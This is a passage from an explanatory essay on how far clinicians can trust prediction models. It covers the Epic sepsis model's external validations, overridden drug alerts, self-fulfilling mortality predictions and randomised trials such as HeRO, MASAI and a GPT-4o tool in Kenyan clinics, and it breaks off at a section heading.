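Participants in these experiments seldom know how often the advice will be wrong, so some may have behaved as they would with a well-tested system at work. Researchers plant so many errors because realistic error rates would require far larger experiments. In the Pakistan trial, the 22 physicians who saw flawed advice judged six cases each, and 66 of the cases had planted errors. At a 5% error rate, each physician would have had to judge 60 cases for the group to see as many errors, which would take more than 12 hours at the trial's pace.

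The table for the biased model could still make a 5% error rate look safer than it is, because it is based on the same harm per wrong prediction at every error rate. Doctors may become less watchful when the software is nearly always right, as the students in the flying experiment did, and so miss a larger share of its errors. Errors may also cluster in one kind of patient. A model that is wrong for 5% of all babies could be wrong for 40% of those with a rare condition.

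## Observation of systems in use: failed validation, ignored alerts and self-fulfilling predictions

Many hospitals have installed prediction models without measuring how often the models are wrong on their own patients. Until a hospital does this, nobody knows the error rate on its wards, whereas in an experiment the researchers decide how often the advice is wrong.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. More than half of US hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis. The model uses a form of logistic regression and updates each patient's score every 15 minutes. The method is simple, but the model is proprietary, so a doctor cannot readily check how it weighs a patient's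 data.

Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and obtained 0.63. The table shows what happened at the threshold they used for alerts (some of the counts follow by subtraction):

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
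|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis at some point in their stay, so staff would have needed to assess about eight patients to find one case. Reassessing patients at every alert to find sepsis arising in the next four hours would have taken 109 assessments per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The alerts also added little to what doctors were already doing. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whose doctors had not given antibiotics promptly.

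Epic and the Michigan researchers measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who led the research, explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic therefore built its model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician intervened.

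Epic objected that the Michigan team had set a low threshold for alerts. It also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. The choice of threshold cannot explain the AUC, which does not depend on any single threshold. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed more cases than the two-thirds it already missed.

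University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study by the university's researchers, in which the model's accuracy depended heavily on when its scores were recorded. The study covered 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, barely better than guessing, with only those from before the first order for a blood culture. Doctors order a blood culture when they already suspect an infection, and the researchers think the model was picking up this suspicion from the record.

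A model like this can easily mislead a doctor who suspects sepsis and orders a culture. If the score then rises because of her order and she takes it as a second opinion, she counts her own suspicion twice.

### One model, many hospitals

The same model also performs differently in different hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the sepsis model and obtained an AUC of 0.65. In one of those studies, which covered nine hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. It performed worst at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common (about 12% of patients), with AUCs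 of 0.54 and 0.56.

Epic's reported accuracy held up for some of its other models but not all. Patel and colleagues obtained a pooled AUC of 0.79 for Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, close to Epic's own figure of 0.80. For Epic's index of patients nearing the end of life, the pooled AUC was 0.76, well below Epic's figure of 0.89. A hospital therefore can't judge one model by the record of another from the same developer.

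Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, built with a more complex method. Hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients before switching it on. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and admissions at four US health systems. To compare them, they found the score at which the model flagged 60% of the sepsis cases in each:

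| Health system | AUC | Score needed to flag 60% of cases | Positive predictive value at that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The first version's AUCs at these places ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so the second is clearly better. The second also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis), its AUCs were still between 0.80 and 0.90.

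Most of the alerts are still false, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. A given score also means different things in different places. If each of the four systems set its alert threshold to catch 60% of cases, a score of 30 would set off an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or in Cleveland.

These results have two weaknesses. The researchers had to leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them, and this removed 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases. They also identified sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so an alert that persuades a doctor to do both could help make a doubtful case count as sepsis. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals introduced the new version, which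 is some reassurance.

In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version. Their doctors would learn nothing about the software they were using from the second version's results.

The history of this model supports the view that a clinician may defer to a prediction only if someone has shown that the version she has is reliable for patients like hers, at the point in their illness when she needs the prediction. Use in hundreds of hospitals does not show this. The consultant caring for the newborn baby would need a good record from her own unit or one much like it, based on predictions that staff made while the parents still had a choice.

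### When a good record goes out of date

Even a local record eventually stops being a good guide, because treatments improve, the mix of patients changes and staff start ordering different tests. The older British models for newborns had probably gone out of date in this way.

A hospital that monitors only the AUC could miss this kind of change. Suppose a new treatment cuts deaths from 80 to 70 in every 100 among the sickest babies, and from 20 to 15 among a healthier group. The model would rank the babies about as well as before, but parents told "80%" would be given a figure ten points too high. A hospital needs to compare predicted and actual death rates regularly to find such errors.

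When staff act on a model's predictions, their actions can also change the data on which the hospital tests the model. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues describe this as a widely recognised problem with no standard solution.

### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Researchers have studied overrides of drug-safety alerts more than overrides of prediction models. These alerts appear when a doctor prescribes a drug that may interact with another or cause an allergic reaction. Most apply a fixed rule that the doctor can understand, so these overrides reveal little about trust in opaque models, but they do show how doctors behave when software interrupts them all day. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) note in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that many studies have found frequent overrides.

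In the most extreme case, staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* gives a figure of 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. For 37.7% of the alerts, the record contained no reason for the override. Reviewers assessed a sample of 307 alerts and found that staff had most often been wrong to override warnings about drug allergies.

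A high override rate may mean that most alerts are irrelevant. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers read the medical records behind 382 alerts and judged 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. A doctor who dismissed all 382 without reading them would have been right about more than 90% of them but would have missed the 28 relevant ones. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts in the whole system was probably higher.

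Doctors overrode fewer alerts when someone had already removed the less important ones. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug interaction alerts at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where doctors accepted 40% of them. Reviewers judged 338 of 496 sampled overrides (68%) appropriate. Many of the other 158 put patients at risk of heart damage, a sharp fall in blood pressure or serotonin syndrome (a dangerous drug reaction). The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so their colleagues' overrides may have been appropriate more or less often.

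By the earlier formula for overrides, a success rate of 68% is good enough only if wrongly dismissing a warning is less than about 2.1 times as bad as needlessly obeying one. The calculation is rough because "appropriate" was the reviewers' opinion of the decision, and many patients who receive a risky combination of drugs come to no harm.

There is less evidence about sepsis alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports at second hand that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. An unacknowledged alert isn't necessarily an override, since the doctor may never have read it. To learn whether doctors are right to override alerts, a hospital would have to record which alerts doctors considered and rejected, and follow those patients.

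### TREWS and the patients whose doctors responded quickly

Clinicians responded much more often to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals, and that staff entered an assessment for 89% of them. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they assessed. The researchers had no alert records from the system TREWS replaced, but studies at other hospitals found that fewer than 20% of patients flagged by criteria like the old system's had sepsis.

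More accurate alerts are one likely reason for the better response. The developers had also designed TREWS to alert staff only after a sign of organ trouble, which would tend to reduce false alarms but delay some warnings. The 38% is not an independent measure of accuracy, though, because the staff who confirmed the cases had just seen the alert, which may have influenced them.

The developers' study of patient outcomes has attracted more attention. It covered 590,736 patients, and the main analysis concerned 6,877 with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. The researchers compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. After they adjusted for how ill the patients were, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group.

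Mirugwe calls this study a "trial", but nobody assigned patients to a quick or a slow response. Clinicians probably respond sooner when a case is clear, and clear cases may do better anyway. An invented example shows how large the resulting difference can be. Suppose that the speed of the response makes no difference to anyone's survival:

| | Confirmed within three hours | Not confirmed within three hours |
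|---|---|---|
| Clear cases (10% die) | 800 patients, 80 deaths | 200 patients, 20 deaths |
| Puzzling cases (20% die) | 400 patients, 80 deaths | 600 patients, 120 deaths |
| All cases | 13.3% die | 17.5% die |

The death rate is 4.2 percentage points lower among patients with a quick confirmation, even though confirming quickly saved no one. Adjusting for severity would remove this difference only if the hospital had recorded which cases were puzzling. Quick confirmations may also be more common on well-staffed wards, where patients get better care in other ways.

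The result also does not show that TREWS saves lives, because all 6,877 patients in the analysis had an alert and there was no comparison group without one. Even if quick treatment saved some of these patients, their doctors might have treated them just as quickly without the software.

### How a prediction of death can make itself true

A sepsis alert prompts treatment, so a correct alert may prevent the harm it predicts. A prediction that a baby will die can instead cause the death, because it may lead people not to treat him.

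Suppose a model accurately gives each of 100 babies an 80% risk of death despite active treatment. With treatment, 80 of them would die and 20 would live. The staff regard 80% as hopeless, the parents accept their advice, and all 100 babies receive comfort care and die. The records will show that the model predicted a high risk of death and that every baby died. They won't show the 20 who could have lived, because nobody can tell which they were.

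These deaths may also distort the next model. If developers fit it to these records without accounting for treatment, it will give such babies a risk of death close to 100%, and the next consultant will have even less reason to offer treatment. The recorded death rate would be inflated even if the unit treated some of the babies. If half of the 100 had received treatment, 40 of those 50 would have died along with all 50 untreated babies, and the records would show a death rate of 90%.

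A careful auditor could notice that 100 deaths are more than the 80 predicted, so a check of calibration would show that something had changed. The AUC would conceal it. Add 100 healthier babies with a predicted risk of 20%, all of whom receive treatment throughout:

| | All 200 babies treated | Only the healthier 100 treated |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk 80% | 80 die, 20 live | 100 die, 0 live |
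| Predicted risk 20% | 20 die, 80 live | 20 die, 80 live |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Twenty more babies die, and the model's AUC rises from 0.80 to 0.92. A hospital that monitored only AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

### Two theorems about accuracy after deployment

The rising AUC is not a quirk of these numbers, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023). They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it to choose treatment. They call it harmful if some group of patients then has worse outcomes than before. Their first theorem is that a model can be both. It rests on these assumptions:

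- The treatment, the outcome and the one fact that the model uses each have only two possible values.
- Before the model arrived, doctors treated either everyone or no one.
- Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, so that one group gets the treatment and the other doesn't.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

The proof also requires that neither outcome be certain in either group, so, strictly speaking, a few of the untreated babies in the example would have to live.

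Suppose the treatment improves survival in both groups, and doctors used to treat everyone but now treat only the group with the better predicted survival. The model is harmful because the patients who lose the treatment do worse. Their prospects were already worse, so the gap in survival between the groups widens, patients become easier to rank, and the AUC rises. This happens whether the AUC was initially high or low, so a good external validation beforehand does not rule out this harm.

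Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients predicted to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The centre now withholds the treatment from patients who would have benefited and gives it to those who benefit little, while the model's AUC goes up.

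A model's measured accuracy can also fall because doctors act on its predictions successfully. Suppose that, without treatment, 40 of 100 patients the model labels high-risk and 10 of 100 it labels low-risk would have a heart attack. Doctors give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk, preventing 20 heart attacks. The two groups' risks are now closer, so the AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital that withdrew the model because of this drop would lose a tool that was helping to prevent heart attacks.

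The direction of change in AUC can therefore be interpreted only if one knows what the model predicts and how doctors treated patients before it was introduced. If the model predicts survival, a rising AUC in this simple setting is a sign of harm when doctors used to treat everyone, and of benefit when they used to treat no one.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could help explain results such as the Epic model's poor validation in 2021. An alert that led doctors to prevent sepsis would lower the AUC. But this probably doesn't explain most of Epic's problem, because the later Michigan study found AUCs of both 0.87 and 0.53 for the same hospital stays just by changing which scores it counted.

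The second theorem concerns calibration. Suppose a model was well calibrated before doctors used it, so that 80% of the patients it gave an 80% risk died. If it is still well calibrated after doctors start using it, 80% of such patients still die. The death rate in that group has not changed, and the same reasoning applies to the other group. Either the doctors are treating patients as they did before, or they have changed the treatment only where it makes no difference to the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions.

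That conclusion is a little too strong, because the theorem concerns only the predicted outcome. If doctors used the model to stop ventilating babies whom ventilation could not save, the death rate would stay the same, but the babies would suffer less. Even a model that changed no treatment could help parents prepare for the outcome.

The theorem also assumes that everyone with the same prediction gets the same treatment. In a real unit, 100 babies with a predicted risk of 80% differ in many other ways, and staff who look at more than the prediction might save five of them through better decisions and lose five others through worse ones. The model would still be perfectly calibrated, even though the decisions had changed ten babies' outcomes.

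Neonatal units also treated some infants in the grey zone and not others before they had models. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such mixed policies to later work. In simulations within their simple setting, they found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme treatment effects. In some simulations, the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The theorems and simulations show that a hospital cannot rely on accuracy alone to detect harm, but they do not show how often such harm occurs.

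A hospital that uses a mortality model should therefore record which patients received treatment as well as who died, and watch whether fewer patients predicted to do poorly are getting treatment than before. Changes in outcomes over time are still hard to interpret because other things in the hospital change too, so van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer randomised trials.

### Prognosis that depends on what hospitals do

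Predictions can be self-fulfilling even without software. Lantos (2026) argues in *When facts are not fixed* that survival rates at the edge of viability depend partly on earlier decisions by doctors and hospitals, who then use those rates to justify making the same decisions again.

*When the facts aren't really facts* illustrates its argument with two imaginary babies born at 23 weeks. Staff at one hospital expect a poor outcome and don't give the mother steroids. Her baby is born limp, receives comfort care and dies within hours. At the other hospital, the mother gets steroids and the baby gets intensive care. Two years later, the child has a moderate developmental delay but is walking. Each hospital can cite its own results as evidence that its policy is realistic.

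Lantos also gives a real example from 2017, when the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists reported survival of 5% to 6% for babies born before 23 weeks. That figure combined babies who had received active treatment with babies who had not. The neonatologist Keith Barrington objected that this made the results of choices about treatment look like the natural limits of medicine.

Matthew Rysavy and colleagues measured this effect in 2015, using records of 4,987 babies born before 27 weeks at 24 US hospitals. At 22 weeks, about 5% of all the babies survived, compared with 23% of those who received active treatment. At least a quarter of the hospitals treated every baby born at 22 weeks, while another quarter treated fewer than 8%. Differences in treatment rates accounted for 78% of the variation between hospitals in survival at 22 and 23 weeks.

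The 23% may be too high for the babies who went untreated, because doctors may have chosen to treat the stronger ones. But a doctor who tells a mother "5%" when her baby would be treated is misleading her with the wrong figure, even if it was calculated correctly.

Adding "despite active treatment" to a prediction removes much of the problem, but not all of it. A unit that seldom treats babies at 22 weeks has little practice and may get poor results when it tries, so its survival rate among treated babies also reflects its past choices. The most useful figures for parents are the survival rates among treated babies at the hospital where theirs will be born and, if they could still get there in time, at a more experienced hospital.

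This doesn't make prognosis arbitrary. Most of the treated babies in the 22-week group died, and no change of policy would have saved all of them. Lantos rejects the idea that the data are useless. He recommends that doctors tell parents where their figures come from, record early decisions as provisional, and use time-limited trials of treatment, in which staff start intensive care with agreed goals and review it after some days.

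A trial of treatment weakens the self-fulfilling loop, because clinicians and parents see how the baby responds before they make a final choice. But babies who die anyway will have spent the trial in intensive care, and some parents may find it harder to stop treatment than never to have started. Parents who would want treatment only if the chance of survival were at least 25% might accept a few days of it but not several weeks.

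### Keeping the skill that an override needs

A clinician can usefully override a model only if she can still judge patients without it. Doctors who work with software every day may get worse at this. The first prominent evidence came from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI programs can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using such a program. They compared only colonoscopies performed without it, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The uncertainty interval for this fall of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely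 explanation.

Loss of skill is only one of the remaining explanations. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the program, and the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. Critics also pointed out that the centres became much busier. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors miss more adenomas.

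Doctors found adenomas in about 25% of the examinations with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before they had the program. This does not establish whether they lost skill. The program may have made up for only half of the skill they had lost, or adenomas may have been less common among the later patients and the doctors as good as ever. A stronger study would follow doctors with and without the program over the same months, and would have them examine some of the same recorded images at the beginning and end.

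Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from judging how ill a baby is. A neonatologist who uses a mortality calculator still examines every baby, whereas a colonoscopist with AI may search the screen less carefully. The greater risk on a neonatal unit may be to trainees, who could learn to report the calculator's figure without learning to estimate the risk of death themselves.

If skills do fade, a clinician's record of good overrides also goes out of date. A consultant whose estimates were more accurate than the model's in her first year with the software may no longer do better after five years of seeing its estimate before making her own.

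## Trials that measure patient outcomes

The study of TREWS could not show whether the sepsis alerts saved lives, because every patient in its main analysis had an alert. A randomised trial adds a comparison group. Researchers randomly choose which patients' clinicians see a model's prediction, then compare the two groups' outcomes. If the groups are large, they should be similar in everything else that affects survival, including things nobody recorded, such as how puzzling each case was.

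A trial also measures the effect of how clinicians respond to predictions. If a doctor dismisses a good warning or follows a bad one, that changes the results of the group whose doctors see the warnings. A model's AUC on stored records is the same whether doctors would obey, ignore or misread it. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, a review of software that reads heart tracings, therefore calls for trials of even very accurate models.

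### Access and deference

Most trials vary only whether clinicians can see the prediction and leave them free to decide how to use it, so they test the effect of access to the model. To test deference, researchers would have to compare clinicians who must follow the model with clinicians who see the same output and use their own judgement.

A successful trial of access does not show whether deference would do better or worse. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 20 would die without extra treatment. When doctors see the flag and choose whom to treat, only 16 die. Two invented explanations fit this result:

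| | Deaths if the flag is hidden | Deaths if doctors see it and decide | Deaths if doctors treat everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment saves 6 patients and kills 6 others | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| Treatment saves 6 patients and harms nobody | 20 | 16 | 14 |

In the first row, the doctors choose well, treating five of the six patients who benefit and only one of the six whom the treatment kills. In the second row, they fail to treat two patients whom the treatment would have saved. A trial that hid the flag from half the doctors would give the same result in both cases. But a rule that doctors must always follow the flag would cause four more deaths in the first case and prevent two in the second.

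### A heart-rate monitor for very small babies

One of the largest randomised trials in premature babies tested a monitor called HeRO. A premature baby's heart rate often varies less than usual and briefly slows down in the hours or days before doctors recognise sepsis. The monitor uses logistic regression to turn these changes into a score, which is the baby's risk of sepsis over the next 24 hours divided by the average risk.

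*Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring* (Moorman, Carlo and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial of 3,003 babies weighing under 1,500 grams at nine US hospitals. Every baby had the monitor, but staff could see the score for only half of them. The researchers taught staff to examine the baby and consider blood tests when the score rose, but did not require any particular response.

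The death rate was 8.1% among babies whose scores staff could see and 10.2% among the others, a difference of one death for every 48 babies monitored. The uncertainty interval for the difference, calculated from the published counts, runs from almost zero to about four percentage points.

The trial's main outcome was the number of days a baby spent alive and off a ventilator during the next 120 days. This averaged 95.9 with the score visible and 93.6 without, a difference that chance could explain (P = 0.08). Death was one of four secondary outcomes. If the monitor had no effect and the four outcomes were unrelated, there would be about a 19% chance of a "significant" difference in at least one. The mortality result is therefore less secure than its P value of 0.04 suggests, although none of the nine hospitals had higher mortality among babies with a visible score.

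The benefit seems to have come from better care of infected babies. Among babies with proven sepsis, 10.0% died within 30 days when staff could see the score, compared with 16.1% when they could not. Staff who could see the score also took about 10% more blood cultures. Extra testing can make the death rate among infected babies look lower by uncovering mild infections, but proven sepsis was about equally common in the two groups.

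Moorman and colleagues did not report how often staff examined a baby after the score rose, so nobody can say how closely staff followed it. *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine*, written by the team behind the monitor, stresses that the trial had "no alerts, alarms, thresholds, or mandated actions". The trial supports giving staff the score, but not a rule such as "start antibiotics whenever the score reaches four".

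The lack of such a rule is probably one reason the monitor has not become standard care, as a sepsis researcher argues in a blog post, Road to CEPAS 2026's *The Honest Problem* (2026). Neonatologists who see the score climb may order one of several blood tests, start antibiotics or wait, and no trial has compared these responses. A hospital that buys the monitor has to write its own policy. The neonatal unit in Rotterdam did so in 2018, when it combined heart-rate monitoring with blood tests for inflammation under a local guideline. *Introducing heart rate variability monitoring combined with biomarker screening* (Kurul, van Ackeren and colleagues, 2022) reports a non-randomised study of this change.

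Hospitals may have had other reasons to hesitate. The trial did not show a benefit on its main outcome. The monitor's maker supplied the equipment and helped manage the data, and two of the researchers owned shares in the company. Price may also have been a concern, and *Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring to improve survival* treats adoption as a decision that hospitals and insurers have yet to make.

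### A warning that the patient may die

Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues (*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, 2024) randomised 15,965 patients of 39 physicians in Taiwan. They tested a neural network that predicts death from electrocardiograms (ECGs). It warned the physician when a patient's risk score was higher than that of 95% of the general population. Roughly a tenth of emergency and hospital patients scored that high.

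Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% of the control group had died. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients died, was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99. The true benefit could therefore be anything from almost no lives saved to about 13 per 1,000 patients. Death was this trial's main outcome, but according to Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, it was not the main outcome in any of the 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI. Of the trials covered by a 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, only this one showed a mortality benefit as its main result.

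The reduction was concentrated among patients with high-risk ECGs, as one would expect if the warnings caused it. Among these patients, 0.2% of those in the alert group died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% of controls. The difference is large, but if a tenth of the patients had high-risk ECGs, it comes from only about 20 deaths among controls and one or two in the alert group.

Physicians received a report and a warning, and could respond as they thought best. They gave more intensive care to high-risk patients in the alert group, so the warnings evidently changed what some of them did. The trial's abstract doesn't report how often physicians followed the warnings, and Lin and colleagues say it is not yet clear how the alerts prevented deaths. The result is good evidence for giving physicians access to an opaque model, since they could look at the patient again without knowing how the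 network had reached its warning. It doesn't show that they should have moved every flagged patient to intensive care. Some of the researchers may profit from sales of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

The warnings prompted extra care, so the trial did not test whether patients benefit when clinicians use a prediction of death as a reason to stop treatment, as they might for the baby in the hypothetical case.

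### Mammograms with one reader or two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could safely select the mammograms that need only one radiologist. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings, or within two years of the last one, after screening missed them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20%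 or more. The confidence interval ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the method narrowly met this criterion.

This does not establish that the software reduces interval cancers. Gommers told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the trial was too small to show superiority. The saving in radiologists' time is better established. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that their reading workload fell by 44%.

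Sensitivity rose from 73.8% without the software to 80.5% with it, while specificity stayed at 98.5%. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, so sensitivity would have risen to about 78% even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000. Part of the increase could therefore come from finding slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed the women. The expert panel thinks this unlikely because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But harmless cancers also tend to be small and confined to the breast, so only longer follow-up can show whether the panel is right.

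MASAI comes closer than the other trials to testing deference. The software's score determined how many radiologists read a woman's mammogram, and the trial compared this rule with the usual one. A screening service that assigns most women a single radiologist because of their scores is deferring to the software about how many radiologists are needed, and has good evidence for doing so.

The evidence does not extend to diagnosis, because a radiologist still read every mammogram and normally decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. AuntMinnieEurope's *Swedish group investigates how AI can enhance breast screening*, written early in the trial, describes one planned exception, which was to defer to the software and automatically recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the result was an obvious false positive. The trial did not test this rule separately, because women in the software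 group had the triage, the marks and the recall rule together.

MASAI also tested only one version of the program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. This update looks harmless or better, but a hospital could not have known that from the trial.

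### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most patients. Its "AI Consult" tool sends an officer's notes, without the patient's name, to the language model GPT-4o, then shows a green, yellow or red signal with comments. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of 39,849 visits, reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool, though this does not necessarily mean their patients were healthier.

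To test the tool's effect on patients' outcomes, a larger research team then randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without it (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The main outcome was "treatment failure" within 14 days, which included events such as a return visit with the same symptoms, an emergency referral, a missed diagnosis or death. An expert panel judged which cases counted as treatment failures, without knowing which officers had the tool.

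Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment rarely reverses the direction of a result. It probably did so here because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. For example, one clinic had 1,088 patients in the tool group and 401 controls, while another had 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller reduction.

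The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that officers with the tool wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the notes may have improved more than the care did.

Some patients may still have benefited. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed an officer who credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. She had heard an abnormal sound through her stethoscope, which the tool could not have detected, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. One case cannot show how often the tool helps, but a trial that counts all treatment failures could miss rare successes like this.

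Unlike most of the other trials, this one measured compliance. The panel reviewed 1,000 cases with a red alert and rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered only 284 of the officers' decisions justified.

Even if all 232 refusals were among the 716 unjustified decisions, officers had followed the advice at least partly in the other 484. Much of the criticism therefore seems to be about partial compliance, which suggests that officers relied on the advice too little. Still, they should not necessarily have obeyed every red alert, because the panel considered 42 pieces of advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The panel also gave opinions about decisions, and nobody compared outcomes under full and partial compliance. The trial supports continued access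 for research, with closer attention to why officers did not follow good advice. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might give better advice.

### Predictions that nobody acted on

*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial of 23,745 people in England, in which Hill and colleagues used a machine-learning model to identify those at high risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Clinics offered a diagnostic test to high-risk people in one group and gave everyone else routine care. Doctors diagnosed an irregular rhythm in 5.6% of high-risk people in the group offered testing and 4.9% of those in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

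Among those who took the test, the figure was 9.4%. The model seems to have found people worth testing, and the programme might have worked if more of them had taken the test. But people who accept a test may differ from those who don't, perhaps because they already have symptoms, so comparing only the tested people with the whole control group loses the protection of randomisation, as did sorting patients by how quickly their doctors responded in the TREWS study.

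A hospital trial of a different ECG model, which screens for hearts that pump weakly, had a similar result. Doctors confirm that condition with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, 17.1% of patients in the AI group had the scan, compared with 17.3% of controls. Death rates were 4.3% and 4.5%. These were secondary outcomes, so it remains unclear whether doctors chose better which patients to scan. But a large fall in deaths was unlikely if the number of scans did not change.

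Neither trial is evidence that the model was wrong, but a manager who bought either model because it was accurate, expecting fewer deaths or many more diagnoses, would have been disappointed.

### Trials of the rule for overriding

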